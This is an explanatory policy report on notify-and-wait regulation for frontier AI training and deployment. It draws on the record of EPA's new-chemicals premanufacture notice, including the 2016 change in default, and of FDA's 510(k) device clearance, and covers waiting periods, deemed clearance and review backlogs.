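# Notify-and-wait rules for frontier AI: advance notice, waiting periods and the regulator's power to object

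## What a notify-and-wait rule is and why it is proposed for AI

A notify-and-wait rule requires a company to tell a regulator in advance what it plans to do and then wait a fixed period. The company may go ahead after that unless the regulator objects. Congress created two well-known American examples in 1976. One is the premanufacture notice (PMN), which a company files with the Environmental Protection Agency before making or importing a new chemical. The other is the 510(k), which a company files with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a medical device it says is equivalent to one already on the market. Both have changed a good deal since. Current notification rules for the most capable AI systems don't require companies to wait, but several people inside and outside the industry think they should.

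### Four questions

Names are a poor guide to how strict a rule is. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens "register" with the US government under the Federal Select Agent Program, which sounds like putting one's name on a list. But Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, count the program among regimes that require approval, and it comes with security checks, handling rules and inspections. Four questions get past the label:

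1. Must the company give notice in advance?
2. Must it then wait?
3. Can the regulator object, and on what ground?
4. What does silence mean?

The waiting period is the time after notice during which the notifier may not begin the activity. It can last longer than its stated length, because a regulator can often suspend it, or "stop the clock", usually while the notifier supplies missing information. An objection is a regulator's decision, made within the period, to stop the activity or attach conditions to it. The regulator's power depends heavily on the permitted grounds for objection. A regulator that may object only on proof of imminent catastrophe has much less power than one that may object because the notice lacks detail.

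The law has to set a default outcome for when the waiting period ends and the regulator has not responded. Under deemed clearance, the notifier may proceed. Some laws instead make the notifier keep waiting until the regulator makes a written finding, called an affirmative determination.

| Kind of rule | Advance notice? | Wait? | Objection? | Silence means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and reporting | Not for each activity | No | No | Nothing |
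| Plain notification | Yes | No | No | Nothing; work may already have begun |
| Notify-and-wait | Yes | Yes, for a fixed period | Yes, on a ground in the law | The notifier may proceed |
| Licensing | Yes, as an application | Yes, until a decision | The regulator can refuse | The applicant keeps waiting |

Reporting requirements are among the lightest rules. Public companies in the United States, for example, file annual and quarterly financial reports under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, but they keep operating while officials read them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) gives an AI example of plain notification, in which a developer tells the government about a large training run before it starts and can start the same day. The premanufacture notice (PMN) for new chemicals was the textbook notify-and-wait rule until Congress rewrote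 the chemicals law in 2016. Medicines are a familiar example of licensing, since a manufacturer may not sell a new drug until the regulator has approved it.

Notify-and-wait rules have no sharp boundary. One that also requires an affirmative determination is close to a licence with a target date. A waiting period alone, however, does not make a rule notify-and-wait. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that legislation include "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days between training a new model and using it for the company's own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The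 AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), with a rule that only models trained at least nine months earlier may be used in AI research. Auditors would check that companies comply, but the restriction on a model would end after the wait, without an official having to judge that particular model. Amodei's outline does include a power to block releases and internal training, but according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, that power belongs to a separate principle, on testing and auditing.

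### The AI terms

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, using a large body of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the run uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Writers disagree about the exact definition. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, define it by capability alone. An earlier definition by Anderljung and colleagues also required that the model could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, but they conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a regulation. Lawmakers have tended to use training compute instead, and Belfield describes 10^26 FLOP as the threshold that had become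 standard by 2024. Capability would be a more direct test, Belfield explains, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, whereas they plan the size of a training run in advance. Compute is still only a rough proxy for capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to small models that beat much larger ones at mathematics and coding.

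Release means making a model available outside the company, through a chatbot, a paid connection for other firms' software, or a free download of the weights. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of the model, whether or not it is later released. A rule that applies only to release misses this use. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that keeps a powerful model in-house to make money on the financial markets. Amodei's speed limit addresses a different internal use, in which the model helps to build its successor.

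### A running example

Suppose a developer plans a 100-day training run on 200,000 chips, each delivering 10^15 operations a second and costing $2 an hour. The developer is invented. Together its chips perform 2 × 10^20 operations a second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run comes to

2 × 10^20 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^27 operations.

At $2 per chip per hour, 200,000 chips cost $9.6 million a day, or $960 million for the 100-day run, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

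Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so this run would be about 86 times as large. It would pass the 10^26 FLOP threshold on its sixth day. If a law required notice only after a run had crossed that threshold, the developer would already have spent about $56 million by the time it had to notify the regulator.

### Early proposals: permission first

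Early writers on premarket oversight of AI mostly favored requiring permission. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed a federal agency that would approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell or distribute them. Tutt, then a Justice Department lawyer, was writing when self-driving cars were the pressing case. The agency might, for instance, require a driving algorithm to match the safety per mile of a typical vehicle driven in 2012, and might approve it only for highways. It could also use gentler tools, chiefly disclosure, which the article calls "soft-touch" regulation, in contrast to "hard-edged" premarket approval.

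Six years later, Anderljung and colleagues extended the discussion to general-purpose models. They wanted registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and they discussed three ways to get developers to comply with safety standards: voluntary certification, penalties from a supervisory authority, and licences to deploy a model or perhaps to develop one. A notify-and-wait rule would fall between penalties, which come after a breach, and licences, which come before any activity.

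Licensing had prominent supporters at the time. *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND both backed it before the US Senate, and that a framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley called for it. Others soon opposed it, including R Street in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, and opposition has continued. In August 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the US state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that officials need the power to stop or discourage a release when a model carries a serious risk of catastrophe, but that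 this power should not be too broad.

Under Belfield's staged approach, companies would first notify the government of planned runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps need approval for particular runs. A fixed waiting period in which the government could object would be a natural intermediate stage, although Belfield does not single it out.

### The case for a middle path

The argument for stopping there has several premises, and they are not equally secure.

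The case for such a rule starts from the claim that the government has to act before some harms occur. Tutt argued that lawsuits and market reputation would correct algorithmic harms too slowly, because responsibility is hard to trace and some of the harms would be grave. Anderljung and colleagues add that frontier models can develop dangerous capabilities unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and that thieves can copy a model before its developer releases it. The premise looks solid for models that are stolen or offered as free downloads, because nobody can recall them, but it is weaker for a model that the developer runs on its own servers and can switch off.

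On this argument, registration and plain notification inform the government but don't stop a training run. The information is valuable because, as Belfield points out, governments used to learn of new models from public announcements or when a company chose to tell them. But an official alarmed by the example developer's notice must look for another law to act under, and the run goes ahead in the meantime. Each day of the run adds 1.7 × 10^25 operations, not far short of the total used to train GPT-4.

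Licensing has the opposite defect, since it stops every covered run, even harmless ones, until an official acts. An understaffed agency could then halt the field by falling behind. Anderljung and colleagues are sympathetic to licensing but would keep it for the highest-risk activities, and only where other approaches look inadequate. They worry that heavy rules would burden safety research and that regulation can strengthen incumbents.

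How much this counts against licensing depends on how dangerous one thinks the next model is. Someone who expects catastrophe will welcome the delays a slow agency causes, and may find a fixed wait far too mild. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international deal. A notify-and-wait rule is a middle path that appeals mainly to people who think most frontier training runs should go ahead but a few perhaps should not.

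Proponents like the rule because it gives the regulator a chance to intervene at a bounded cost. If the example developer's chips stood idle for an entire 30-day waiting period, the worst case, the wait would cost 30 × $9.6 million = $288 million, or 30% of the chip cost of the run. In practice it should cost less, because the developer can file while it is still installing the chips, or put them to other work. The developer may also lose ground to rivals during the wait. Lotz quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's own six-week training delay "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Still, unlike an applicant for an open-ended licence, the developer knows the longest possible delay on the day it files, but only if the law limits how often, and for how long, the regulator may pause the waiting period.

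The number of notices should be manageable. Ball and Ramakrishnan count 5 to 10 frontier developers in the United States, and Belfield, writing in 2024, expected each company to make such a run once or twice a year. That gives 5 to 20 notices a year. Notices for release or internal deployment would add to the total.

### Can the regulator judge in time?

Everything above assumes that the regulator can read a notice and reach a sound view before the waiting period ends, and this assumption is the one most open to doubt.

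Part of the difficulty is staffing. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a shortage of technical expertise in government, and Schuett and colleagues base their recommendations on the assumption that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator that knows much less than the companies it oversees risks capture, meaning it ends up serving the industry. More funding and hiring could fix some of these problems.

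A notice filed before training describes a model that does not exist yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's capabilities are hardest to determine during training and may not be settled until training ends, so even an excellent official with 30 days and full access would have to guess what the example run will produce. A notice filed before release or internal deployment is easier to judge because the model can be tested by then.

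If the premise fails, the rule works much like either plain notification or licensing. With deemed clearance, the developer is delayed by a month and the public gets little more than plain notification would provide, along with a false impression that somebody has checked. If the law requires an affirmative determination, the developer must wait for as long as the agency cannot decide, as it would for a licence.

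A narrower version of the premise seems easier to defend. Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators are better at assessing whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If so, the agency in the example can ask who will have access to the weights, which tests the developer will run and at what points in the 100 days, and which result would make the developer stop, without having to predict what the model will be able to do. Belfield's similar list of what a developer might submit covers expected capabilities and risks, information security, and evaluation plans. The agency would still depend heavily on what the developer chooses to show it. The AI Futures Project would rather give the job to outside assessors with employee-level access, but it expects companies to press those assessors to find their AI safe and thinks it difficult to build an institution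 that can withstand the pressure.

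## How the premanufacture notice for new chemicals works, and what changed in 2016

For almost forty years, a company that had notified the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of a new chemical could start making it after 90 days if the agency had not acted. Since June 2016, the company has had to wait for EPA to make an affirmative determination. Few notice rules have operated under both defaults, so the record of section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) is unusually useful to anyone choosing between them. But the comparison is imperfect because Congress changed the legal test for objecting at the same time, and EPA never got the staff it thought the new work needed.

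### From notice to first batch

A chemical is new if it does not appear on the TSCA Inventory, EPA's list of substances that any company may make or import. Under section 5 of TSCA, anyone who wants to make or import a new chemical commercially must notify EPA at least 90 days beforehand. The duty also covers a "significant new use" of a chemical already on the list. EPA designates those uses by rule, after considering factors such as the expected volume and how much the use would increase people's exposure.

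*Chemical Regulation*, a comparison of American, Canadian and European law by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists the contents of a premanufacture notice: the chemical's identity, the production process, expected volume, intended uses, likely exposures and releases, disposal and by-products. The company must also submit any test data it already holds on health or environmental effects, but it can file a complete notice without running any tests unless EPA orders them under a separate section of the Act.

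GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) lists 13 steps in the review. Within one to three days of receipt, staff check that the notice is complete, and the 90 days begin only once it passes. One manufacturer told GAO that it spent six weeks dealing with errors in EPA's filing software before the agency accepted its notice as complete. Scientists then work out where the chemical would go in the environment and how toxic it might be to people and wildlife, while engineers estimate releases and workplace exposure. Assessors combine these findings to estimate the risk. Finally, a case manager discusses the result and any restrictions with the company.

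Subject to the Act's confidentiality rules, EPA must publish a summary of the notice within five working days, usually naming only the chemical's general class. It may extend the 90-day review period for good cause, to at most 180 days in total, but it must publish its reasons, and the company can challenge the extension in court. A company can also agree to suspend the review period for longer, and EPA often gets that permission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*.

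EPA must issue any order restricting the chemical at least 45 days before the review period ends, and the order takes effect when the period expires. Without an extension, the agency has only the first 45 days to read the notice, assess the chemical and write the order. In practice, it usually negotiates a consent order with the company. GAO's examples of terms include further testing, protective equipment for workers, hazard labels, and limits on use or on releases to water.

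After EPA clears a chemical, the company must file a notice of commencement within 30 days of first making or importing it, and EPA then adds the chemical to the Inventory. Many notified chemicals never reach this stage. By June 2016 EPA had received 54,592 submissions but only 14,206 notices of commencement, although the submissions include exemption requests, which do not lead to a notice of commencement.

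Once a chemical is on the Inventory, any other company may make it without filing a notice, and a consent order binds only the company that signed it. EPA therefore generally issues a significant new use rule, which requires everyone else to notify the agency before departing from the order's terms. A regulator that attaches conditions to one notifier's activity will need a similar rule if others can copy the activity.

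### The shorter tracks

Section 5 exempts some chemicals from the full review. A company can make small quantities for research without any notice, as long as it tells the researchers about any health risks it has reason to suspect. To test-market a chemical, it can apply for an exemption, which EPA must grant or refuse within 45 days.

The low-volume exemption matters most in practice. It covers a chemical if the company will make or import no more than 10,000 kilograms of it a year, and the review period is 30 days. The company may use the chemical only for the purposes in its application. EPA does not add the chemical to the Inventory, so a competitor must file its own notice. EPA sometimes also requires the applicant to accept further limits on processing, use or disposal as a condition of the exemption.

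Exemption requests have become about as common as full notices. GAO counted 2,573 requests and 2,623 notices between the 2016 amendments and November 2024. In fiscal 2024, requests outnumbered notices 242 to 192.

EPA's regulations let an applicant treat a low-volume exemption as approved if 30 days passed without action, and this default remained for years after Congress removed it from the main track. In December 2024 EPA amended the regulations so that manufacture must wait for its approval. The same rule barred PFAS, a large family of very persistent fluorinated chemicals, from the exemption and set out how the agency handles incomplete notices and notices that companies amend during review. *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, suggests that the changes may reduce delays. It also reports that EPA was missing the 30-day deadline and that the firm expects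 this to continue for the rest of 2026.

By the end of March 2025, 79 applications on the 30-day track were overdue. To catch up, EPA staff grouped them by similar uses or characteristics, so that one analysis could serve several chemicals. According to SEJ's summary of the Bloomberg Law story, staff assessed all 79 and another 27 in April and May, and EPA reached final decisions on 80% of the applications.

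### What the old default let through

Before 2016, a company could start manufacturing a new chemical when the review period ended unless EPA had acted to stop it, and the law made it hard for EPA to act. To restrict a chemical while waiting for better data, the agency had to show that it lacked enough information to evaluate the chemical, and that the chemical either might present an unreasonable risk or would reach people or the environment in large quantities. Even then, EPA could only propose an order. If the company contested the proposal in writing within 30 days, the order did not take effect, and EPA had to ask a federal court for an injunction.

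The shortage of data made this worse. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a separate audit, concluded that EPA's reviews gave only "limited assurance" of finding health and environmental risks before a chemical went on sale. Companies had no general duty to test their chemicals, and few did so voluntarily. EPA estimated at the time that most notices contained no test data and only about 15% contained health or safety data.

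EPA filled the gap with structural analogy. Its chemists looked for a tested substance with a similar molecular structure and inferred that the new one would behave similarly. They also used computer models built on the same idea. The method is cheap and fast enough for a 90-day review, but the GAO auditors warned that the models were not always accurate, especially on general health effects. The method is also hardest to apply to a novel chemical, which may have no close match among tested substances. EPA still uses it, and one manufacturer complained to GAO in the 2025 audit that the agency would not identify the chemicals it had used for comparison, so the company could not judge whether the comparison was fair.

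By June 2016, EPA had issued 1,729 consent orders, and companies had withdrawn 2,082 notices when they saw that EPA was about to act. EPA had also issued 1,557 significant new use rules after reviewing notices without a consent order. Together these come to just under 10% of all submissions. The share among full notices was higher, because the total includes exemption requests. Withdrawals outnumbered consent orders, so a count of formal orders alone would miss many cases in which a company gave up because it expected a restriction.

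A low rate of action could mean that most new chemicals were harmless, or that EPA never looked closely. *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff, Ph.D* (Freedhoff, 2026) suggests some of both. Freedhoff helped negotiate the 2016 law as a congressional aide and later ran EPA's chemicals office. There, Freedhoff learned that before 2016 the agency had typically done formal risk assessments on only about 20% of new chemicals. Some of the other 80% went on sale because staff felt confident after a quick look, and others because the 90 days ran out before staff knew enough to be sure. Freedhoff doesn't say how many chemicals were in each group, so the testimony doesn't show how much danger the old default let through.

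### GenX: clearance with conditions

EPA did intervene in the case of GenX, the common name for two closely related fluorinated chemicals. DuPont wanted to use them to make Teflon-type plastics in place of PFOA, a persistent chemical it was phasing out. Because the new chemicals were structurally similar to PFOA, EPA suspected that they would persist in the environment, build up in living things and harm people, wild mammals and birds.

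In January 2009 EPA and DuPont signed a consent order. DuPont could begin production, but it had to capture or destroy 99% of the chemicals that would otherwise leave the process in wastewater or air. It also had to protect its workers and run more toxicity tests.

In 2017 people in Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that their drinking water, drawn from the Cape Fear River downstream of the plant, contained GenX. Chemours, a DuPont spin-off which by then owned the plant, said that another production line there had been releasing the chemical as an unintended by-product since 1980. The capture requirement did not cover those releases because it applied only to the production described in DuPont's notice.

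Tonko (2026), a Democratic member of the House, cites GenX as proof that supposedly safer substitutes can be very dangerous, and treats the new-chemicals program as the first line of defense against costly clean-ups. That is fair, but a stricter default would not have helped with GenX, because the agency spotted the likely hazard and objected before the notified production began. The weakness was in the conditions, which covered the activity as the company had described it but not other sources of the same hazard.

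### The 2016 rule: a finding for every notice

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which Congress passed with near-unanimous support, kept the 90-day period but reversed the default. Manufacture now cannot begin until EPA has reviewed the notice and made one of five findings, and EPA must do this for every notice. Section 5(a)(3) groups these findings into three lettered subparagraphs, each with different consequences.

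| Finding | What EPA must do | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | Restrict or ban it, by an order or by a proposed rule that binds on publication | Only what the order or rule allows |
| EPA has too little information for a reasoned evaluation | Issue an order that limits or bans the chemical as far as needed to protect against unreasonable risk | Start only in compliance with the order, even while tests continue |
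| EPA has too little information, and the chemical may present an unreasonable risk | The same | The same |
| Large quantities will be made, with substantial release or human exposure | The same | The same |
| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | Publish the finding | Start at once, even before the 90 days are over |

The changes to the middle rows are easy to miss because much of the 1976 wording survives. Congress replaced an "and" with an "or", so that a lack of information alone became sufficient grounds for an order. Under the old law, a gap in the data favored the company. Congress also told EPA to disregard costs when judging risk, and to consider groups who are especially exposed or susceptible. It replaced proposed orders with orders that a company can't suspend by contesting them.

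If EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee unless it certifies that the company failed to supply required information or unduly delayed the review. The company still may not manufacture the chemical, and EPA still has to reach a finding.

The refund looks like a poorly designed incentive. A company waiting to sell a product wants a decision far more than it wants its filing fee back, and the refund takes money from the office that is running late. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse said that fees pay for 25% of the new-chemicals program, according to the transcript in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft* (2026).

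Congress also seems to have misjudged how much work it was creating. Freedhoff recalls EPA advising during the negotiations that the new wording would only codify the agency's existing practice. Some of the staff who reviewed new chemicals had heard the same, and said they were shocked when they read the law that passed. If the 20% estimate is right, formal assessments rose from about 20 per hundred notices to 100, with no change in the deadline.

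### Results since 2016

GAO (2023) found that EPA typically met the 90-day deadline in less than 10% of the reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022. This figure slightly understates the delays, because the 90 days start only after the completeness check.

More recent figures come mostly from industry and its lawyers. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, counted 453 new chemicals under review. Of these, 416 had passed the 90-day deadline and 307, about two thirds, had been waiting for more than a year. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond put the backlog at 571 submissions on June 1, 2026, down from 584 in January. Its count is broader and seems to include exemption requests.

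The agency has also been slowing down. According to Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that represents chemical companies, EPA completed 135 cases in fiscal 2025, down from 165 the year before, and the backlog grew by 19. At the 2025 pace, the agency would need more than three years to clear the Council's 453 chemicals, even if no company filed another notice.

Staff shortages explain part of this. Freedhoff told Congress early in the Biden administration that the program had about half the resources it needed, and says this is still largely true. About a quarter of EPA's staff left in the year before the March 2026 testimony. The part of the chemicals office that runs TSCA lost about 40 of some 360 people, and 8 of the 16 division directors in the wider office, which also covers pesticides, left their posts. The number of lawyers who support that office has fallen by about a third.

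Auditors found weak management too. In 2025 GAO reported that EPA's new chemicals division did not follow 7 of 13 key practices for running a federal program and had no systematic process for managing its performance. A 2023 audit by EPA's Office of Inspector General, *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program*, began with hotline complaints and found gaps in the guidance that reviewers need to reach consistent and transparent decisions. EPA agreed to recommendations that included regularly analyzing the division's workforce and workload, but it had not finished the corrective work by November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EPA's FY 2026 Top Management Challenges Include Meeting Statutory Requirements*.

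These numbers need care when applied to AI. EPA received 192 full notices in fiscal 2024, roughly ten times the most that a regulator of frontier training runs might expect in a year. But that regulator would not have EPA's forty years of past cases to compare new ones with.

### Delay or protection?

Manufacturers say the reviews cause needless delay. Of the 19 that GAO interviewed for its 2025 report, 16 said they had experienced delays. Eleven described harm to relations with clients or customers, 10 described financial effects, and 4 said the process had harmed innovation. GAO chose the manufacturers from a random selection of notices, but it warned that the group was too small to represent all manufacturers, and it did not verify their accounts.

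At the March 2026 hearing, Senator Kevin Cramer said that one company now labels its newest products "non-TSCA", meaning that it develops them for every market except the United States. He also said the semiconductor industry reports that a single new chip-making chemical can need up to 15 years of testing and millions of dollars to reach the American market, whereas Europe and Asia grant approvals in under three months. These claims come from an industry with a stake in the rules, but it is plausible that approval is slower in the United States.

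The number of filings has also fallen. EPA's table lists more than 1,000 submissions a year for the years just before the 2016 amendments, including exemptions and changes to them. In fiscal 2024, EPA received 434 notices and exemption requests. The drop is consistent with the wait deterring companies, but higher filing fees may explain some of it, and the two counts may not cover exactly the same things.

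Delay can also reduce safety. Six of the manufacturers told GAO that slow reviews gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. Freedhoff points out that most chemicals on the Inventory entered it in the 1970s without any safety review. The waiting period does not apply to these chemicals, so a customer who cannot get a new product may keep buying a more harmful one.

Environmental groups and their allies base their case on the decades before 2016. Freedhoff thinks that the newer rules, had they existed all along, might have prevented some of the contaminated sites and polluted drinking water the country is now paying to clean up. That is a conjecture, since many of those chemicals were already in use when the law first took effect. It is much harder to dispute the narrower claim that, under the old default, chemicals went on sale without EPA's reviewers knowing whether they were safe.

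The two sides disagree about the cause of the delay. Tonko says that many reviews ran late because EPA was waiting for information from the manufacturer. Richard Engler, a former EPA official who testified in March 2026 for a coalition of companies, denied that missing data is the main problem. He conceded that poor submissions, scarce resources and agency errors all contribute, but put much of the blame on how EPA interprets the phrase "may present an unreasonable risk". By his account, EPA restricts the vast majority of new chemicals and allows one without restrictions only when its hazard is low for both health and the environment, so a company whose chemical has a real but manageable hazard cannot avoid a restriction by running more tests.

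Stricter rules on the content of a notice would shorten the wait if Tonko is right, but would do little if Engler is, and Congress would then have to define the test for objecting more narrowly. GAO's interviews lend some support to each view. Manufacturers blamed their delays on too few staff and on reviewers without enough expertise. But 12 of the 19 also wanted EPA to be clearer about its process or the information it needed, and a notice can lack data because nobody told the company what to send.

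Neither account gives much reason to restore the old default. It kept companies on schedule by letting them proceed when the review period ran out, and the 2016 law revealed how much reviewing the agency had not been doing. But reversing the default did not by itself produce timely reviews. It shifted the burden of an understaffed agency from the public to the companies, which at least have a strong reason to complain about it.

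### Attempts to change the law in 2026

EPA's power to charge fees was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and Republicans in both chambers used the renewal to propose wider changes. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's January draft, *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), would make it harder for EPA to object. To restrict a chemical on grounds of risk, the agency would have to find the unreasonable risk "more likely than not" to occur. EPA could choose whether to issue orders pending better data, and it would judge risk under the uses the company had identified.

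The House draft would put pressure on EPA without bringing back deemed clearance. If EPA missed a deadline, the Administrator would have to explain why in writing and could not delegate the task. Staff would have to meet the company within 30 days of receiving the notice. A company could ask to suspend its review for no more than 180 days, which would limit the informal extensions that now keep cases open. The draft would also let EPA exempt a chemical that another member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had approved for the same use, on the presumption that the approval was sound.

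The Environmental Defense Fund said in a statement, *Draft House Bill Would Gut Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), that the proposal would put Americans' health at risk. Freedhoff objected more specifically to the "more likely than not" test, which also appears in the Senate's version, arguing that EPA might be unable to meet it without the data it was trying to obtain.

The Senate draft, released in February, would sort notices into faster and slower tracks by novelty and complexity, and let accredited outsiders help with parts of the review. It left the length of each review period blank. The more serious problem was that readers disagreed about what would happen when a period ran out. Freedhoff thought the draft might let the chemical go on sale, as under the 1976 rule, and Senator Alex Padilla had the same worry. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation,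 Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) interpreted the draft as allowing this only through a special "stewardship pathway" for limited uses. Since experienced lawyers and a former head of the program disagreed about the default outcome, a draft needs to state it in a separate sentence.

Opposition continued through the summer. In August, SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reported that more than 30 scientists, health professionals and public health advocates had urged the Senate not to weaken the Act. With elections approaching, Congress postponed the amendments. Bergeson's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that a stopgap spending law of September 2 extended the fees only until December 11, 2026.

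Democrats then won both chambers of the Congress that meets in January. In *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thought the old Congress could still renew the fees before it leaves, because they raise revenue, but that larger changes to the Act were unlikely.

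## How the FDA's 510(k) device notice works

FDA's 510(k) reviewers have a narrower job than EPA's chemical reviewers because they compare each new device with one already on the market. This comparison helps FDA decide more than 3,000 notices a year, nearly all within its review goal. But each clearance is only as reliable as the older device used for comparison, which is the basis of most criticism of the program.

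### Who files, and what they compare

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 required the FDA to sort devices into three classes. Class I devices need only follow general rules, such as those on manufacturing and record-keeping. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards. Class III devices typically need premarket approval, a form of licensing in which the company must show with independent evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective.

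A new type of device starts in class III and needs premarket approval unless the company shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed device, in which case it joins that device's class (FDA, *The 510(k) Program*, 2014). The company must notify FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling the device. Most class I devices are exempt from this notice. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014), a law-journal defense of the program, reports that about 98% of the devices that do need premarket review get a 510(k) clearance.

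The company chooses the older device, which is called the predicate. It can be a device sold before May 28, 1976, one that FDA has moved down from class III, or one that itself came through the 510(k) route, so chains of predicates form. The company does not have to pick the newest or safest candidate. A device loses its eligibility if FDA takes it off the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded, but a recall by the manufacturer does not automatically disqualify it.

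### The equivalence test

After confirming that the predicate is valid, FDA's reviewers decide whether the two devices have the same intended use, or general purpose, judging mainly from the proposed labeling. A company may name a different disease or group of patients and still have the same intended use, unless the change raises a safety or effectiveness issue that a comparison with the predicate can't settle. FDA gives the example of a surgical tool cleared for destroying heart tissue, which its maker now wants to sell as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The technology is similar, but the treatment requires much more extensive burning, which can damage the heart's electrical conduction, and the predicate's maker did not have to show that it cured any condition. The new use therefore needs premarket approval.

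The reviewers then compare the device's materials, design, energy source and other features with the predicate's. If these are the same, the device is equivalent. Usually something differs, and they must decide whether the difference raises new questions of safety and effectiveness. Replacing a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos with a laser raises new questions because heat might harm the embryo. A new coating on a knee implant may not, because reviewers already had to ask whether the predicate's coating was compatible with the body and how it affected the implant's attachment to bone, and they can ask the same about the new one.

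If the device raises the same safety and effectiveness questions as the predicate, the company has to answer them with data showing that its device is as safe and effective. Reviewers check the test methods first and then the results. The data can come from laboratory tests and need not include a clinical trial. Congress has told the FDA to request only the minimum information needed to support a finding of equivalence.

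If FDA refuses a device because it has a new intended use or raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, the company must seek premarket approval or use De Novo, a separate route for low- and moderate-risk devices without a predicate. A company refused only for lack of data can file again. FDA wrote in 2014 that only about 10% of its refusals were based on a new intended use and that it rarely refused a device for raising different questions. Most refusals were therefore probably due to missing or unconvincing data.

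### The 1990 switch

Under the 1976 law, a company could start selling a device it considered equivalent if FDA had not objected within the 90 days. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 ended this deemed clearance, 26 years before Congress did the same for new chemicals.

Congress made the change partly by defining substantial equivalence for the first time, in the 1990 Act. The definition largely followed FDA's existing practice, but it included the condition that FDA "by order has found" that the device meets the technical test. Without that order, a device is not legally equivalent, so it stays in class III and the company may not sell it without premarket approval. FDA is still supposed to decide within 90 days, but if it is late, the company has to keep waiting.

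### Clearances, deadlines and the stopped clock

Since an agreement in 2002, device companies have paid user fees toward the cost of review, and FDA has committed to performance goals in return. Its goal for 510(k)s is to decide 95% within 90 "FDA days", which are calendar days when the notice is under review at the agency.

FDA first checks that the notice is complete, which takes about 11 days on average. By day 60 it should tell the company about any substantive problems. If it sends a formal letter asking for additional information, the review clock stops until the company answers completely. Unlike EPA, FDA can suspend a review without the company's consent.

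FDA received 4,151 notices in fiscal 2025, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) gives the results as of June 30, 2026 for those its device center accepted, leaving out notices that accredited outside reviewers handled:

| Notices filed in fiscal 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Accepted for review | 3,867 |
| Cleared | 3,234 |
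| Found not equivalent | 143 |
| Withdrawn, or closed because the company did not reply | 386 |
| Closed for other reasons | 6 |
| Still pending | 98 |
| Average FDA days to a decision | 75.6 |
| Average days waiting for the company | 65.7 |
| Average total days | 141.2 |

FDA found that 4.2% of the devices it decided on were not equivalent. Companies abandoned more than twice as many notices as FDA refused, so the count of refusals understates how many notices fail, as it did in the old chemicals program.

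The update doesn't count the letters that stop the clock, but they must be common, because at least 60% of the decided notices spent 18 days or more waiting for the company. That time doesn't count toward FDA's 90-day goal. FDA met the goal for about 98% of the notices, yet fewer than 40% of decisions came within 90 calendar days of the start of review. Reviewers also use most of the time they have, with at least 40% of decisions coming between FDA days 85 and 90.

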